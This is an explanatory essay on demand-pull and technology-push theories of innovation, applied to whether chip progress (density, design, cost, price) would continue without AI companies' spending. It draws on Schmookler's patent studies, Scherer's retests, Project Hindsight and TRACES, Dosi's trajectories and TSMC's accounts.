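# Demand-pull and technology-push in semiconductor innovation, and whether chip progress depends on AI spending

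## What chip progress is and what could drive it

Demand-pull and technology-push are two accounts of where invention comes from. In the demand-pull account, the size and growth of markets determine how much people invent and in which fields. In the technology-push account, advances in knowledge and engineering determine what people invent and when, largely regardless of current demand. For computer chips, this disagreement now raises the practical question of whether they would keep improving at the same pace if AI companies stopped buying them to train larger models.

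There may be no single answer to whether chip progress depends on AI spending, because several industries make a chip together, each with its own customers, and people use "improving" to mean at least four different things.

### Chips and the companies that make them

A transistor is a tiny electrical switch. A chip, or integrated circuit, is a piece of semiconductor material (nearly always silicon) that holds many transistors wired together. The processors in expensive phones of 2020 had about 100 million transistors per square millimeter, according to Samuel K. Moore's *The Node Is Nonsense* (2020).

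AI accelerators are chips for the calculations that AI models use. The best known are Nvidia's data center GPUs, which descend from graphics chips, and Google's TPUs. An accelerator carries out huge numbers of identical calculations in parallel, often on less precise numbers, while the CPU in a laptop works through varied instructions mostly one after another. Accelerators are worse than CPUs at most other work. *AI Chips* (2020), a report from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, put the gain over CPUs at tens to thousands of times for AI algorithms.

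The three steps in making an AI chip are design, fabrication and packaging, according to IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made*. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design chips but mostly own no chip factories, or fabs. A foundry is a company that runs fabs to make chips designed by other firms. The largest is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). In an earnings release, TSMC (2025) said it pioneered the pure foundry business in 1987. According to the WTO's 2023 report on global value chains, TSMC made well over 85% of the most advanced chips produced in 2022.

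Lithography is the step in the fab that determines how small a chip's features can be. A machine projects a pattern of light onto a silicon disc, called a wafer, that has a light-sensitive coating. Chemical steps then turn the pattern into physical structures, and the fab repeats the process for each layer. Shorter wavelengths print finer features. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers, compared with 193 nanometers in the previous generation. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines.

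Each generation of chip manufacturing technology is called a process node and is named with a length, such as "3 nanometer". For decades, that number matched the length of the transistor's gate, the part that turns the current on and off, and each new node cut that length by about 30%. Cutting both the length and width of a transistor by 30% roughly halves its area, so twice as many fit in the same space. The number stopped matching the gate length in the mid-1990s. Intel's 22-nanometer node of 2011, for example, had gates 26 nanometers long and features as thin as 8 nanometers, according to Samuel Moore. A node number is now a product name, and transistors per square millimeter is the better measure of density.

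An accelerator also needs memory. *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, names high-bandwidth memory as the most expensive component. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it and ship it to TSMC, which packages it with the processor. Foundries and memory makers buy their tools, chemicals and blank wafers from suppliers that interface's *Global semiconductor value chain* places in the United States, Europe and Japan.

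The further back in this chain an improvement originates, the more kinds of customer have helped to pay for it. When an AI company buys an accelerator, its money goes to the designer, who passes part of it to the foundry, which passes a smaller part to ASML and other equipment makers. At each step, the money mixes with payments from other buyers. TSMC's *Business Activities*, a chapter of its annual report for 2025, reports 12,682 different products for 534 customers, among them makers of cars, phones, game consoles and digital televisions.

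### Moore's law and Dennard scaling

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. It started as a claim about cost. The Computer History Museum's *1965* recounts that Gordon Moore, then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, drew a line through five points covering 1959 to 1964. Each point showed the number of components per chip that made the cost per component lowest.

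*Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) explains why there is a number of components per chip at which each component costs the least to make. Adding components spreads the cost of the silicon and the package over more of them, but adding too many lowers the yield, the share of chips that work, so far that the cost per component rises again. The cheapest number was about 50 in 1965. Moore saw it doubling every year and projected about 1,000 for 1970 and 65,000 for 1975, with the manufacturing cost per component falling to a tenth within the first five years. The two-year doubling time came later. CSET describes it as holding from the 1960s until the 2010s, with doublings taking longer since.

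Moore's forecast for 1970 was conditional on manufacturers being able to produce such circuits in moderate quantities. He also noted that they could spread the engineering cost of a large circuit over many identical copies. So Moore assumed a market even in the original statement of the law, though he did not ask what would happen without one.

Dennard scaling is distinct from Moore's law, and for about three decades it made Moore's law far more valuable than transistor counts alone suggest. In 1974, Robert Dennard and colleagues showed that smaller transistors also run faster, and that a chip full of them draws no more power than a chip of the same area with fewer, larger ones. The National Research Council's *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (2012) describes this scaling as shrinking every dimension of a circuit, and its supply voltage, by the same factor κ, typically 1.4 per generation.

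- Each gate (here a small logic circuit made of a few transistors) takes up 1/κ² of its former area, so κ², or about two, fit where one did.
- Each gate switches in 1/κ of the time, so the chip's clock can run κ times faster.
- The energy of one switching event is proportional to capacitance times voltage squared. Capacitance falls to 1/κ because the wires are shorter, and voltage squared falls to 1/κ², so the energy falls to 1/κ³.

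Power per unit of area is the product of gates per area, capacitance, clock rate and voltage squared:

κ² × (1/κ) × κ × (1/κ²) = 1

Twice the gates, 40% more speed, the same heat, and roughly the same cost for the chip.

This stopped in the mid-2000s. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) dates the halt to 2007 and names two physical limits. Engineers could not take the supply voltage much below one volt, and the insulating layer under the transistor's gate leaked badly once it was less than seven atoms thick. Semiconductor Engineering's *Dennard's Law* notes that leakage had been so small for most of the industry's history that Dennard's original paper ignored it. With the voltage fixed, the last term in the formula becomes 1, so power per area doubles with every generation if the clock keeps speeding up at the old rate. Even with a constant clock,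 it rises by a factor of 1.4. By 2006, Dennard, Cai and Kumar were already reworking the theory for a constant voltage in *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions*.

Clock speeds levelled off, but transistors kept shrinking after 2007, helped by a new insulating material. Many buyers wanted faster processors in those years, but their spending did not restore Dennard scaling. The industry could still offer more transistors, but each brought less benefit than before, so progress depended more on how well designers arranged them.

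### Four things "chip progress" can mean

Greater density, meaning more transistors per square millimeter, is the sense of chip progress closest to Moore's law. It comes from foundries and toolmakers, and phones benefit from it as much as AI does. It also advances slowly. TSMC's 2-nanometer process entered volume production in the last quarter of 2025, and TSMC's *Business Report* (2026) schedules the next full node, A14, for 2028. If AI orders vanished, the loss would affect density by reducing these companies' total revenue, but orders from other customers would soften the effect, and years of development already under way would delay it.

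Better chip design means getting more useful calculation out of the same number of transistors. Accelerator designers have done this by running more operations in parallel, moving data around less, and lowering numerical precision. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's throughput. Common formats for AI have gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4, which leaves little room to go further. Gains of this kind can be very large but happen only once. They also have the narrowest set of buyers, since hardware for 4-bit AI arithmetic is of little use to a maker of car electronics. A fall in AI spending should therefore affect chip design before other kinds of chip progress.

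One form of chip progress is a lower cost of making a chip of given performance. This cost falls as engineers track down defects and raise yields, machines run closer to capacity, and staff get better at the work. Economists call the savings that come from accumulated production experience "learning by doing". Moore wrote in his 1965 article that manufacturers could raise yields as high as was "economically justified" through engineering effort, without new science. At the time they had no reason to do so, because the package cost far more than the silicon inside it. Production cost depends on volume, so a smaller market would slow its decline even if nobody cut research budgets.

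Market price is what the buyer pays, including the profit margins of the designer, the foundry and the memory makers, so it can change without a matching change in production cost. Epoch AI reports that in 2025, demand for AI chips drove up memory prices for phones, cars and game consoles, although memory had not become harder to make. Conversely, a collapse in AI orders might make accelerators cheaper within months, as sellers cut their margins, but leave less money to develop better ones later.

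AI forecasters usually track FLOP per dollar, the number of arithmetic operations that a dollar of hardware buys. The measure is convenient because buyers care about it. By Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia's H100 of 2022 cost six times as much as its P100 of 2016 but did seventeen times as much computation per dollar. But the measure combines density, design, cost and margin in one number, so a steady trend does not show which of them sustained it, or which would continue to do so if chipmakers lost their AI customers.

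### Research, factories and wafers

Only part of the money from chip sales pays for progress. Research spending goes into developing processes and designs that do not work yet. Capital spending goes into buildings and machines, mostly for making chips by established methods. Production volume is the resulting output, which foundries count in wafers.

TSMC's accounts for 2025 show how much these differ. The company spent NT$246.4 billion, or about US$7.9 billion, on research. Its capital spending, on buildings and machines, was US$40.9 billion according to AllMind's transcript *TSM Q4 2025 Earnings Call*, about five times as much as its research spending. It shipped 15.0 million wafers, counted as 12-inch equivalents. Revenue in Taiwan dollars rose by 31.6% over 2024, research spending by about 21% and wafer shipments by about 16%. Research spending therefore fell from about 7.1% of revenue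 to 6.5% in a boom year for AI.

The gap has probably widened since. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese-language account of TSMC's October earnings call, reports a capital budget of US$60 to 64 billion for 2026, roughly 50% more than the year before, and nearly 25 construction projects under way. A new fab for an existing node adds to the world's computing power without making any single chip better. Chipmakers can also speed up fab construction fairly quickly in response to orders. TSMC brought forward its second Arizona fab, now due to start volume production in the second half of 2027, while it worked to meet AI demand.

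Capital spending still contributes to technical progress. When a foundry buys machines, the toolmaker uses some of the revenue to fund its own research. A new node also earns back its development cost only if chipmakers build enough capacity to sell chips made on it. AI spending therefore improves chips partly through purchases that look like ordinary expansion in a foundry's accounts.

### Exogenous and endogenous progress

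Economists call progress exogenous to a market when it continues regardless of how much buyers in that market spend, and endogenous when it depends on their spending. Chip progress is exogenous to the market for digital watches. Better chips arrive every few years because buyers of phones and servers pay for them, and they would still arrive if nobody bought another watch. Progress in Google's TPU is endogenous, because Google designs the chip largely for its own data centers and there would be no next TPU if it stopped paying the designers.

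The same technology can be exogenous to one market and endogenous to another, and this can change as a market grows. It also depends on the time period considered. TSMC has already put years of work into A14, so that node would probably appear even if AI orders stopped tomorrow. Later nodes are less certain because most of the spending on them has yet to happen. Chip progress may therefore look exogenous to AI over three years but not over fifteen.

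The size of any hardware overhang depends partly on whether demand-pull or technology-push drives chip progress. A hardware overhang here means computing power that becomes available while some restraint holds back AI training, and that developers could use all at once when the restraint ends. The term has no agreed definition, as *Taboo “compute overhang”* points out. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) used it for a different situation, in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time someone develops the software.

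## The demand-pull view: invention follows the market

In the 1960s, researchers in several disciplines began to explain innovation from the demand side, according to *Pushes and Pulls*, a history of the demand-pull model. The best-known evidence came from Jacob Schmookler, an economist at the University of Minnesota. He counted American patents in each industry and compared the totals with the industry's spending on new plant and equipment. He titled one chapter of his 1966 book, *Invention and Economic Growth*, "The amount of invention is governed by the extent of the market".

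### Railroad patents and railroad investment

Schmookler (1962), in *Changes in Industry and in the State of Knowledge*, studied railroads most closely because he had the fullest data on them. He compared about 90,000 railroad patents, ranging from locomotives to snow removal, with railroad investment and the real price of railroad stocks, his measure of expected profit. Investment and patents moved in long swings of 13 to 23 years, and stock prices turned at about the same times.

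| Turning point | Stock prices | Investment | Patents granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak | 1873 | 1870 | about 1875 |
| Trough | 1875 | 1876 | 1877 |
| Peak | 1889 | 1891 | 1892 |
| Trough | 1891–93 | 1897 | 1898 |
| All-time peak | 1908 | 1911 | 1912 |
| Trough | 1920 | 1917–20 | 1921 |
| Peak | 1928 | 1925 | 1928 |
| Trough | 1935 | 1933–34 | 1936 |

In these data, patents turn up or down after investment does, usually by one to three years. A common explanation of such swings, associated with the economist Joseph Schumpeter, predicted the opposite order, because it held that inventions arrive in waves and businesses then invest to put them to use.

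The true lag was probably shorter. Schmookler dated patents by when the Patent Office granted them, about a year after application before the First World War and about two years after application between the wars. He dated investment by when railroads installed equipment, not when they decided to buy it. So he concluded only that inventing and investing rose and fell together. That still makes invention an unlikely cause of the swings, since a cause should come before its effect.

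Investment and patents both reached their all-time highs around 1911. If each wave of invention had set off the next wave of investment a decade or two later, investment should have peaked in the 1920s. Schmookler's team also dated about 250 important inventions, in case only those mattered, but they did not consistently lead investment either. They led it at six turning points, lagged it at six and tied at two, even though he settled doubtful turning points so as to give them the lead. Traffic looked like a better explanation, because growth in railroad output and employment generally turned one to seven years before investment did.

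Schmookler could not tell whether investment itself prompted invention or whether inventors and investors responded to the same prospects. The distinction matters little to the demand-pull view, because demand for rail service drives invention in either case.

He argued that sales matter because developing a given improvement costs about the same whether the product sells in thousands or in millions, while the reward grows with sales. He also noticed that inventors have an easier task when customers are buying equipment anyway. A new locomotive then only has to beat other new locomotives on total cost. When railroads aren't already buying, owning and running the new locomotive has to cost less than just running the ones they have.

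The 1966 book extended the comparison to as many as 23 industries. Scherer (1982), in *Demand-Pull and Technological Invention*, reports that differences in investment accounted for 85 to 92% of the variation in the number of patents on equipment for each industry. The elasticity was close to 1, so an industry that invested twice as much had about twice as many patents directed at its needs.

The pattern was less consistent outside railroads. It fitted petroleum refining well, where investment and invention grew first with the demand for kerosene and again with the demand for gasoline. In farming, patents fell after about 1915 while investment in machinery tended to rise, though Schmookler's counts left out tractors, which may explain some of the gap. In papermaking, he thought major inventions might have driven investment.

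Schmookler's team looked for what had prompted roughly 1,000 important inventions in railroads, farming, papermaking and refining. Where the records mentioned a stimulus, it was almost always an industrial problem, and in only one or two cases a scientific discovery. Schmookler compared science to "a book on a reference shelf", which inventors took down when they needed it. But he did not think demand explained everything. He accepted that science may have made many of the inventions possible, and he likened economic change and knowledge to the two blades of a pair of scissors. He also exempted from his demand explanation the pioneering inventions that create an industry, since there can be no railroad investment before there are railroads.

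### Market size and expensive inputs

Schmookler's argument was about the size of the market, while an earlier one, made by the British economist John Hicks in 1932, was about prices. Hicks argued that when one input to production becomes expensive relative to others, inventors look for ways to use less of it. He wanted to explain why most inventions save labor, and his answer was that capital in Europe had grown faster than the workforce for centuries, making labor relatively expensive. He called such inventions "induced" and the rest "autonomous", and saw no reason for autonomous inventions to favor one input over another.

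Economists now use "induced innovation" for both ideas, but Hicks's argument concerns the kind of invention people make, while Schmookler's also covers how much they invent. An AI boom could have both effects. It enlarges the market for accelerators, which rewards any improvement to them, and it raises the price of memory, which rewards designs that need less of it.

In *Directed Technical Change* (2002), MIT economist Daron Acemoglu combines the two effects in one model of which inputs new technology will favor when companies develop whatever is most profitable. The price effect directs invention toward scarce inputs, because the goods made with them sell for more, while the market-size effect directs it toward abundant inputs, because there are more of them to use the new technology.

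Which effect is stronger depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily producers can replace one input with another. If the ratio of skilled to unskilled workers rises while existing technology is held fixed, the relative profit from inventing tools for skilled workers changes in proportion to that ratio raised to the power (σ − 1)/σ. If σ is 2, doubling the ratio raises the relative profit by about 41%, so the market-size effect is stronger. If σ is 0.5, the same doubling halves the relative profit, because the price of what skilled workers produce falls so far. Lecture notes for MIT's *14.452 Economic Growth* describe the market-size effect as often the more powerful.

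Acemoglu used the model to suggest that technology in the late twentieth century favored skilled workers because their growing numbers made it more profitable to invent tools for them. If employers can substitute easily enough between skilled and unskilled workers, the new tools can even raise the relative pay of the group that has grown.

### How strongly innovation should respond

A small model of one company shows how large the market-size effect should be. The company spends x on research and gets x^λ units of innovation, where λ is a number between 0 and 1. Each unit of innovation is worth V per unit of market, and the market has size M. The company picks x to make its profit as large as possible:

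profit = V·M·x^λ − x

It keeps adding research until the last dollar spent brings in exactly one dollar. Taking the derivative with respect to x and setting it to zero gives

λ·V·M·x^(λ−1) = 1

Solving for research gives

x = (λ·V·M)^(1/(1−λ))

and raising this to the power λ gives innovation:

x^λ = (λ·V·M)^(λ/(1−λ))

So research varies with M^(1/(1−λ)), and innovation with M^(λ/(1−λ)). The exponents are the two elasticities.

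| | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of research | 1.25 | 2 |
| Elasticity of innovation | 0.25 | 1 |
| Innovation if the market doubles | +19% | +100% |
| Innovation if the market halves | −16% | −50% |
| Innovation if the market shrinks by 90% | −44% | −90% |

The number λ is the percentage gain in innovation from one percent more research, and it is lower for harder problems. Where engineers have already used up the easy ideas, a second team working on the same problem adds little, so λ is low. A larger market then has a weak effect on innovation, because returns fall so quickly that it justifies less extra research, and that research also yields less.

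Multiplying the first-order condition by x shows that the company always spends the same share, λ, of what its innovations bring in. Schmookler had noted that many companies set research budgets as a fixed percentage of sales, and he thought this practice was more sensible than it looked.

The model also shows how an outside observer could easily mistake steady progress during a slump for evidence that demand doesn't matter. With λ at 0.2, a field that lost half its customers would keep 84% of its innovation, even though the market funded all of its research.

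The formula assumes a company can cut its spending by any amount, but some real projects have a minimum cost, and a smaller market may end such a project altogether. The model also covers a single decision by a single company, so it leaves out rivals, delays and the rise in researchers' pay when every company hires at once. *The Simple Microeconomics of Induced Innovation* treats a more general case, in which the innovator divides spending among several research activities. Diminishing returns guarantee a single best level of spending in that case too.

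### Need, demand and reverse causation

By the late 1970s, several studies had concluded that market demand was the dominant influence on innovation, and writers on government policy quoted them widely. Mowery and Rosenberg (1979), in *The influence of market demand upon innovation*, reviewed this work and judged many of its findings invalid. They objected mainly that the studies defined "demand" so broadly that almost any influence could count.

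Chidamber and Kon (1993), in *A Research Retrospective of Innovation Inception and Success*, explain the distinction Mowery and Rosenberg wanted between human wants and demand. Wants are endless, so an investigator can find one behind any successful product. Demand in the economist's sense is how much buyers will buy at each price, and a demand-pull explanation should identify a shift in that demand. People wanted a cure for tuberculosis for centuries before they had one, so the want cannot explain when the cure came.

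Meyers and Marquis's 1969 study of successful innovations shows how much the definition of demand mattered. Chidamber and Kon report that market factors were the main origin of 45% of the innovations, manufacturing of 30% and a technical opportunity of 21%. Meyers and Marquis combined the first two and classed three-quarters of the innovations as responses to demand. But a factory manager's desire for a cheaper process is not evidence that customers want more of the product.

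Studies that compared successes with failures found that the successful companies had paid more attention to users, but this is close to true by definition, because a product that nobody wants does not succeed. Most of these studies also relied on interviews with managers, who remember a customer's recent request more readily than a scientific result from fifteen years earlier.

Much of this criticism does not apply to Schmookler, who measured demand in dollars of investment rather than by managers' recollections of what users needed. Mowery and Rosenberg objected instead to his use of patents to measure innovation, because most patents never reach the market and many commercial innovations are not patented.

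Reverse causation is a more serious problem for Schmookler. Better equipment gives companies a reason to buy, so investment and patents could be correlated because invention drives sales. His work on timing answers this fairly well for railroads, but not for industries where he lacked yearly investment data, and he concedes the possibility in his remarks on papermaking. Comparisons of accelerator sales with accelerator performance have the same problem, since AI companies buy more chips partly because the chips have improved.

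Mowery and Rosenberg held that innovation needs both demand and technical possibility, and that governments would wrongly cut basic research if they believed in demand alone. The end of Dennard scaling supports their view that technical possibility is necessary, because buyers' money could not reverse it.

### Retests with better data

Schmookler drew his 23 industries largely from older trades such as apparel, lumber and paper, and the patents he used made up only 6 to 8% of the American total. F. M. Scherer, an economist at Northwestern University, set out to repeat the test across all of manufacturing. He collected 15,112 patents that the United States issued to 443 large corporations between June 1976 and March 1977. Four students with technical training read each patent and recorded which industry had produced the invention and which would use it, choosing from 245 categories.

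Scherer also found a link between demand and invention, but a weaker one than Schmookler had. Investment by the industries that use capital goods explained 54% of the variation in patents on those goods, compared with 85 to 92% in Schmookler's work. When Scherer left out car assembly, car parts and steel, which invested heavily but drew few inventions, the figure rose to 65%. For industrial materials, demand explained only 15 to 20% of the variation.

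The elasticities were lower too, at 0.69 for capital goods and 0.44 to 0.59 for materials, so a doubling of the market went with clearly less than a doubling of patents. If patents measure innovation, these figures imply a λ between about 0.3 and 0.4 in the one-company model. This estimate is rough because patents measure innovation unevenly. The car industry spent $3.55 million on research and development per patent, while the average for all the companies was $588,000.

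Some of Scherer's results support the demand-pull view. Demand explained 58% of the variation in equipment that companies sold to other industries, compared with 44% for processes that companies invented for their own use. So demand can reach inventors at outside suppliers through purchases, as it does when a foundry orders equipment from a toolmaker.

Scherer found less support for Hicks's idea. Industries where wages had risen unusually fast did not attract more capital-goods inventions, and the estimated effect was slightly negative. This is only an indirect test, though, because Scherer counted all capital-goods inventions, not just those that save labor.

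The result hardest to reconcile with a pure demand-pull view came when Scherer sorted patents by the industry that produced them. Industry sales explained 24% of the variation in patenting. The share rose to 81% when he also accounted for how rich each industry's technical knowledge was, using seven broad groups he had defined in advance. An extra dollar of sales in electronics was associated with about eight times as many patents as in mechanical industries.

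Schmookler anticipated this point in his 1966 book. He thought that fields with rich knowledge would produce more inventions than others, and that demand would decide which users those inventions served. Scherer's figures fit this account reasonably well, but they fit rather badly with the stronger claim that the market alone sets the total amount of invention.

Both men also left out the inventions most like a computer chip. Schmookler excluded motors, bearings and other devices used in many industries, because he could not assign them to a single one. Scherer dropped the 34% of his patents whose uses were too broad to trace. So neither study measured how much the invention of a general-purpose component depends on any one group of buyers.

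Comparisons between industries can also mislead because larger industries tend to have more investment and more patents, even if neither affects the other. Alfred Kleinknecht and Bart Verspagen avoided this problem in a 1990 re-examination of Schmookler by comparing growth rates across 46 Dutch sectors. They also measured research spending instead of patents. Companies decide on research before they know what it will produce, so it is harder to argue that successful inventions created the demand. Kleinknecht and Verspagen still found a significant relationship between growth in demand and growth in research spending, although companies that expect their research to bring in sales would produce some of the same pattern.

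## The technology-push view: knowledge sets the pace

The technology-push view starts from the premise that people cannot buy what nobody knows how to make. Its classic statement is *Science The Endless Frontier* (Bush, 1945), a report to the US president by Vannevar Bush, an electrical engineer who had directed the government's wartime research office. Bush called basic research the "pacemaker of technological progress". He argued that new products rest on new principles, which basic research has to supply first. In a passage that Tufts Now (2025) quotes, he warned that a nation relying on others for basic knowledge would see slow industrial progress.

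Bush also wrote that scientists do basic research without thought of practical ends. Stokes, in *Completing the Bush Model*, notes that many readers took this as a definition, although Bush defined basic research by its search for general laws. They came to see science and practical use as separate stages, with knowledge flowing only from the first to the second.

In *Science, Invention and Economic Growth* (1974), the economist Nathan Rosenberg argued for technology push without assuming this one-way flow. He took Schmookler to be claiming that the supply of inventions is almost perfectly elastic, so that any industry could buy more inventions at the same price as any other. Rosenberg objected that the price varies enormously between fields because the sciences behind them matured at different times.

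Inventors mechanized cotton spinning in the 1760s and 1770s using mechanical principles that craftsmen already understood. Effective treatments for bacterial infection came more than a century later, after the rise of bacteriology. Sick people had been paying doctors for useless treatments all along, so weak demand does not explain the delay. Demand may explain why people looked for both inventions, but the state of knowledge explains much better why one came so long before the other.

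### Two attempts to trace inventions to their sources

In the 1960s, two US government agencies sponsored studies that traced inventions back to the research behind them, and the studies reached nearly opposite conclusions.

| | Project Hindsight | TRACES |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Department of Defense | National Science Foundation |
| Sample | 20 weapon systems and other military equipment | Magnetic ferrites, the video tape recorder, oral contraceptives, the electron microscope, matrix isolation |
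| Earliest research counted | After the Second World War | 1850s |
| Share of events from research with no practical mission | 0.3% | About 70% |

*Project Hindsight* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969) describes how teams of specialists compared systems, including the Polaris and Minuteman missiles and a transport aircraft, with their predecessors. The teams listed the science and technology that each older system had lacked and traced each item to "events", each of which was a new idea together with the first work to test it. They had about three months per system and found 710 events in all.

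In 61% of these events, the objective was to meet a specific system requirement. Sherwin and Isenson, who ran the project, reported that a recognized defense need had motivated nearly 95% of the events, and that only 0.3%, or about two of the 710, came from undirected science. Counting every event equally is a weakness, because one of the few credited to basic science was the creation of the transistor.

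*Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science* (TRACES, 1968) followed five innovations much further back. They included magnetic ferrites, which are compounds used in computer memory, and matrix isolation, a laboratory method for trapping reactive molecules in a frozen gas. Research with no practical mission peaked 20 to 30 years before the innovation.

Hindsight may have found so little of this research because it covered too short a period. By its own figures, basic research aimed at an assigned problem took about nine years to appear in a system, while some undirected research took 20 years or more. A study that starts in 1945 and ends in the 1960s will miss most research with that long a lag. Sherwin and Isenson accepted that their results did not cast doubt on the value of undirected science over 50 years or longer. They thought it mostly reached engineers as established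 theory, through textbooks and university courses, which a search for separate events would tend to overlook.

Hindsight also differed from TRACES in comparing each system with a predecessor, which left out whatever knowledge the two systems had in common. *Project Hindsight*, Sherwin and Isenson's 1967 article in *Science*, reports that the older systems had been in use 10 to 20 years earlier, and that only 10% of the innovations behind the improvement existed when engineers designed the older systems. So Hindsight mostly measured how people improve existing kinds of technology, while TRACES measured where new kinds come from. For chips, the next process node resembles the first case and the original transistor the second. Both studies looked only at successes, so neither shows how often research of either kind produces no innovation.

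### Paradigms and trajectories

The Italian economist Giovanni Dosi offered a way to fit the two patterns together in *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories* (1982), taking the idea of a paradigm from Thomas Kuhn's history of science. According to the STEPS Centre's short summary of the article, which has the same title, Dosi objected that demand-pull theories treat technical progress as a choice from options that already exist, and that technology-push theories leave out economic activity.

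A technological paradigm is the shared outlook of the engineers in a field, including which problems they think matter, the scientific principles and methods they apply, and their standards for comparing designs. A trajectory is the path of improvement that results when many engineers share a paradigm. Products tend to improve along a few dimensions for decades. Dosi and Nelson (2009) argue in *Technical Change and Industrial Dynamics as Evolutionary Processes* that if technology were perfectly malleable, buyers with different needs would instead pull products in ever more directions.

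The change of paradigm from vacuum tubes to transistors gave engineers different problems to solve, although buyers still wanted better electronics. Engineers working on vacuum tubes tried to control heat loss, maintain the vacuum, make the tubes smaller and keep them reliable. With transistors, heat loss became relatively less important and miniaturization much more important.

Dosi applied the theory to semiconductors in *Technical Change and Industrial Transformation* (1984), and miniaturization has since become its standard example. While Dennard scaling lasted, smaller features suited nearly every kind of customer, so engineers rarely had to choose which to serve. Epicoco mapped this trajectory in *Knowledge patterns and sources of leadership* (2013), using 41,787 US patents, most from 1976 to 2008, and the 121,393 citations linking them. European organizations lost much of their technical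 standing over that period while South Korea and Taiwan gained it, yet miniaturization continued. It is therefore hard to credit the trajectory to one country's companies or customers, though worldwide demand could still have sustained it.

Advances in chipmaking also created new technical problems. Engineers largely designed chips by hand before the 1980s. Chips with more than a million transistors were too complex for that, so engineers developed software to design and test circuits. By the 1990s, transistor counts were growing faster than designers' productivity, even with these tools. The need for design software came from the growing complexity of chips rather than from customers asking for it.

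Demand still has two large roles in Dosi's theory. Buyers influence which improvements engineers try first within a paradigm, as the military and space programs did for early semiconductor devices. Market size also affects how much effort each paradigm receives. Dosi and Nelson give Schmookler's example of patents on cars and tractors rising with sales while patents on horseshoes fell. But current knowledge limits what demand can achieve. Dosi and Nelson doubt, for instance, that any energy price could now produce a low-energy way of making hyperpure silicon.

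In a 1994 review, the economist Christopher Freeman concluded that most innovations described as demand-led were fairly minor steps along established trajectories. In the early years of synthetic materials, drugs and dyestuffs, invention often came before the market, the reverse of the order Schmookler described. This matches the exception Schmookler made for inventions that create an industry.

A long, steady trajectory can look independent of demand even when it isn't. Dosi and Nelson describe learning curves, in which unit cost p depends on cumulative production X:

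p = α·X^β, with β below zero

Suppose each doubling of cumulative production cuts cost by 20%. If cumulative production doubles every two years, cost falls by 20% every two years, and a chart of cost against time shows an exponential decline that seems to depend only on time. But if annual production then stopped growing, cumulative production would take longer and longer to double, and the decline would slow. Chip output also grew exponentially for most of the history of Moore's law, so it is unclear from the trend alone whether progress depended on time or on cumulative production.

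### Moore's law as a shared timetable

Chip companies came to use Moore's law as a plan. To move to a new node, a chipmaker needs a lithography machine, light-sensitive coatings, masks that carry the circuit pattern, inspection tools and design software, all ready at about the same time. Different companies make them, and each has to start work years ahead. A supplier may lose all its sales for that node to a rival if it finishes late, but it has no buyers if it finishes before the others.

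Dosi and Nelson argue that extrapolating a technology's trajectory makes engineers less uncertain about what the technology will offer, though not about what it will cost to get there. In the early 1990s, the US Semiconductor Industry Association turned such an extrapolation for chips into a written roadmap. The roadmap became international later in the decade, and its last edition appeared in 2016. For each of about the next fifteen years, it set out what each part of the chipmaking process would have to achieve, and it marked the requirements that nobody yet knew how to meet. These shared dates reduced the risk for suppliers, who could see where to direct their research and when chipmakers expected to buy.

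A toolmaker and a chemical supplier might each have to spend $100 million to be ready for a node. Each would earn $150 million in sales if both were ready in the same year, and nothing if it were ready alone. Each would therefore invest only if it expected the other to invest. With the same available knowledge and customer demand, the node could arrive on time or be delayed, depending on what the two companies expected of each other.

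A self-fulfilling schedule is hard to classify as push or pull, because neither a discovery nor any particular customer's orders set its dates. But the schedule works only within limits that both views recognize. It could not keep Dennard scaling going, and it would not have lasted if companies had stopped expecting to sell enough chips to recover their costs.

A shared timetable could therefore either soften or worsen the effect of a fall in demand. Companies might keep investing through a slump because each fears missing the next node. Or, if one very large buyer left for good, they might all push back their dates together, and progress would slow by more than expected from the lost revenue alone. TSMC's public date for its A14 node now gives its suppliers and customers a similar schedule to plan around, but a single foundry can move its date more easily than a whole industry can.

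### Who pays for the push

The main objection to technology-push theories is that they treat knowledge as if it arrived by itself, when somebody has to pay for it. Bush knew this, since his report argued for public funding of research. Hindsight offers some evidence that it matters who pays. In the main period studied, the Pentagon spent about $10 billion on science and technology. Industry and other agencies spent about $6 billion, or about 40% of the total, but supplied only 5% of the knowledge used in the weapons.

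Even if engineering advances set the pace of chip progress, that pace can still depend on AI spending. After a collapse in AI spending, progress would continue at the same pace only if other sources funded the engineering.

Most economists came to hold that invention needs both opportunity and demand, as Mowery and Rosenberg had argued. The one-company model from the previous section can express this with one more term. Let K stand for how rich the available knowledge is, so that research spending x yields K·x^λ units of innovation. When the company chooses its most profitable level of research, innovation becomes

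K^(1/(1−λ)) × (λ·V·M)^(λ/(1−λ))

The effects of K and M multiply, so there is no innovation if either is zero. With λ at 0.5, doubling the market doubles innovation, while doubling K quadruples it, because better knowledge makes each research dollar more productive and also justifies more research spending. This fits Scherer's finding that an extra dollar of sales went with far more patents in electronics than in mechanical industries. However, the model takes K as given, and in chips a good part of K comes from research that earlier sales paid for.

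### A test across 307 industries

In *Demand-pull, technology-push, and the direction of technological change* (2021), Kerstin Hötte, an economist at the Alan Turing Institute, looked for both effects in data on 307 US manufacturing industries from 1977 to 2012. She built a network with two layers, one connecting industries that buy goods from each other and the other connecting industries whose patents cite each other. She then tested whether changes in either layer predicted an industry's output and patents five years later, allowing for lasting differences between industries.

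Her results favor technology push. An industry later had higher output and more patents when the industries whose patents it drew on had patented more. A larger market did not predict more patents. The estimated elasticity was −0.006, statistically indistinguishable from zero, whereas Scherer's comparison between industries had given 0.69 for capital goods. The push effects were strongest after 2000 and in a group that includes metals, machinery and electronics. Semiconductors fit the pattern, ranking third in patents in 1977–82 but not entering the top ten by output until 1997–2002.

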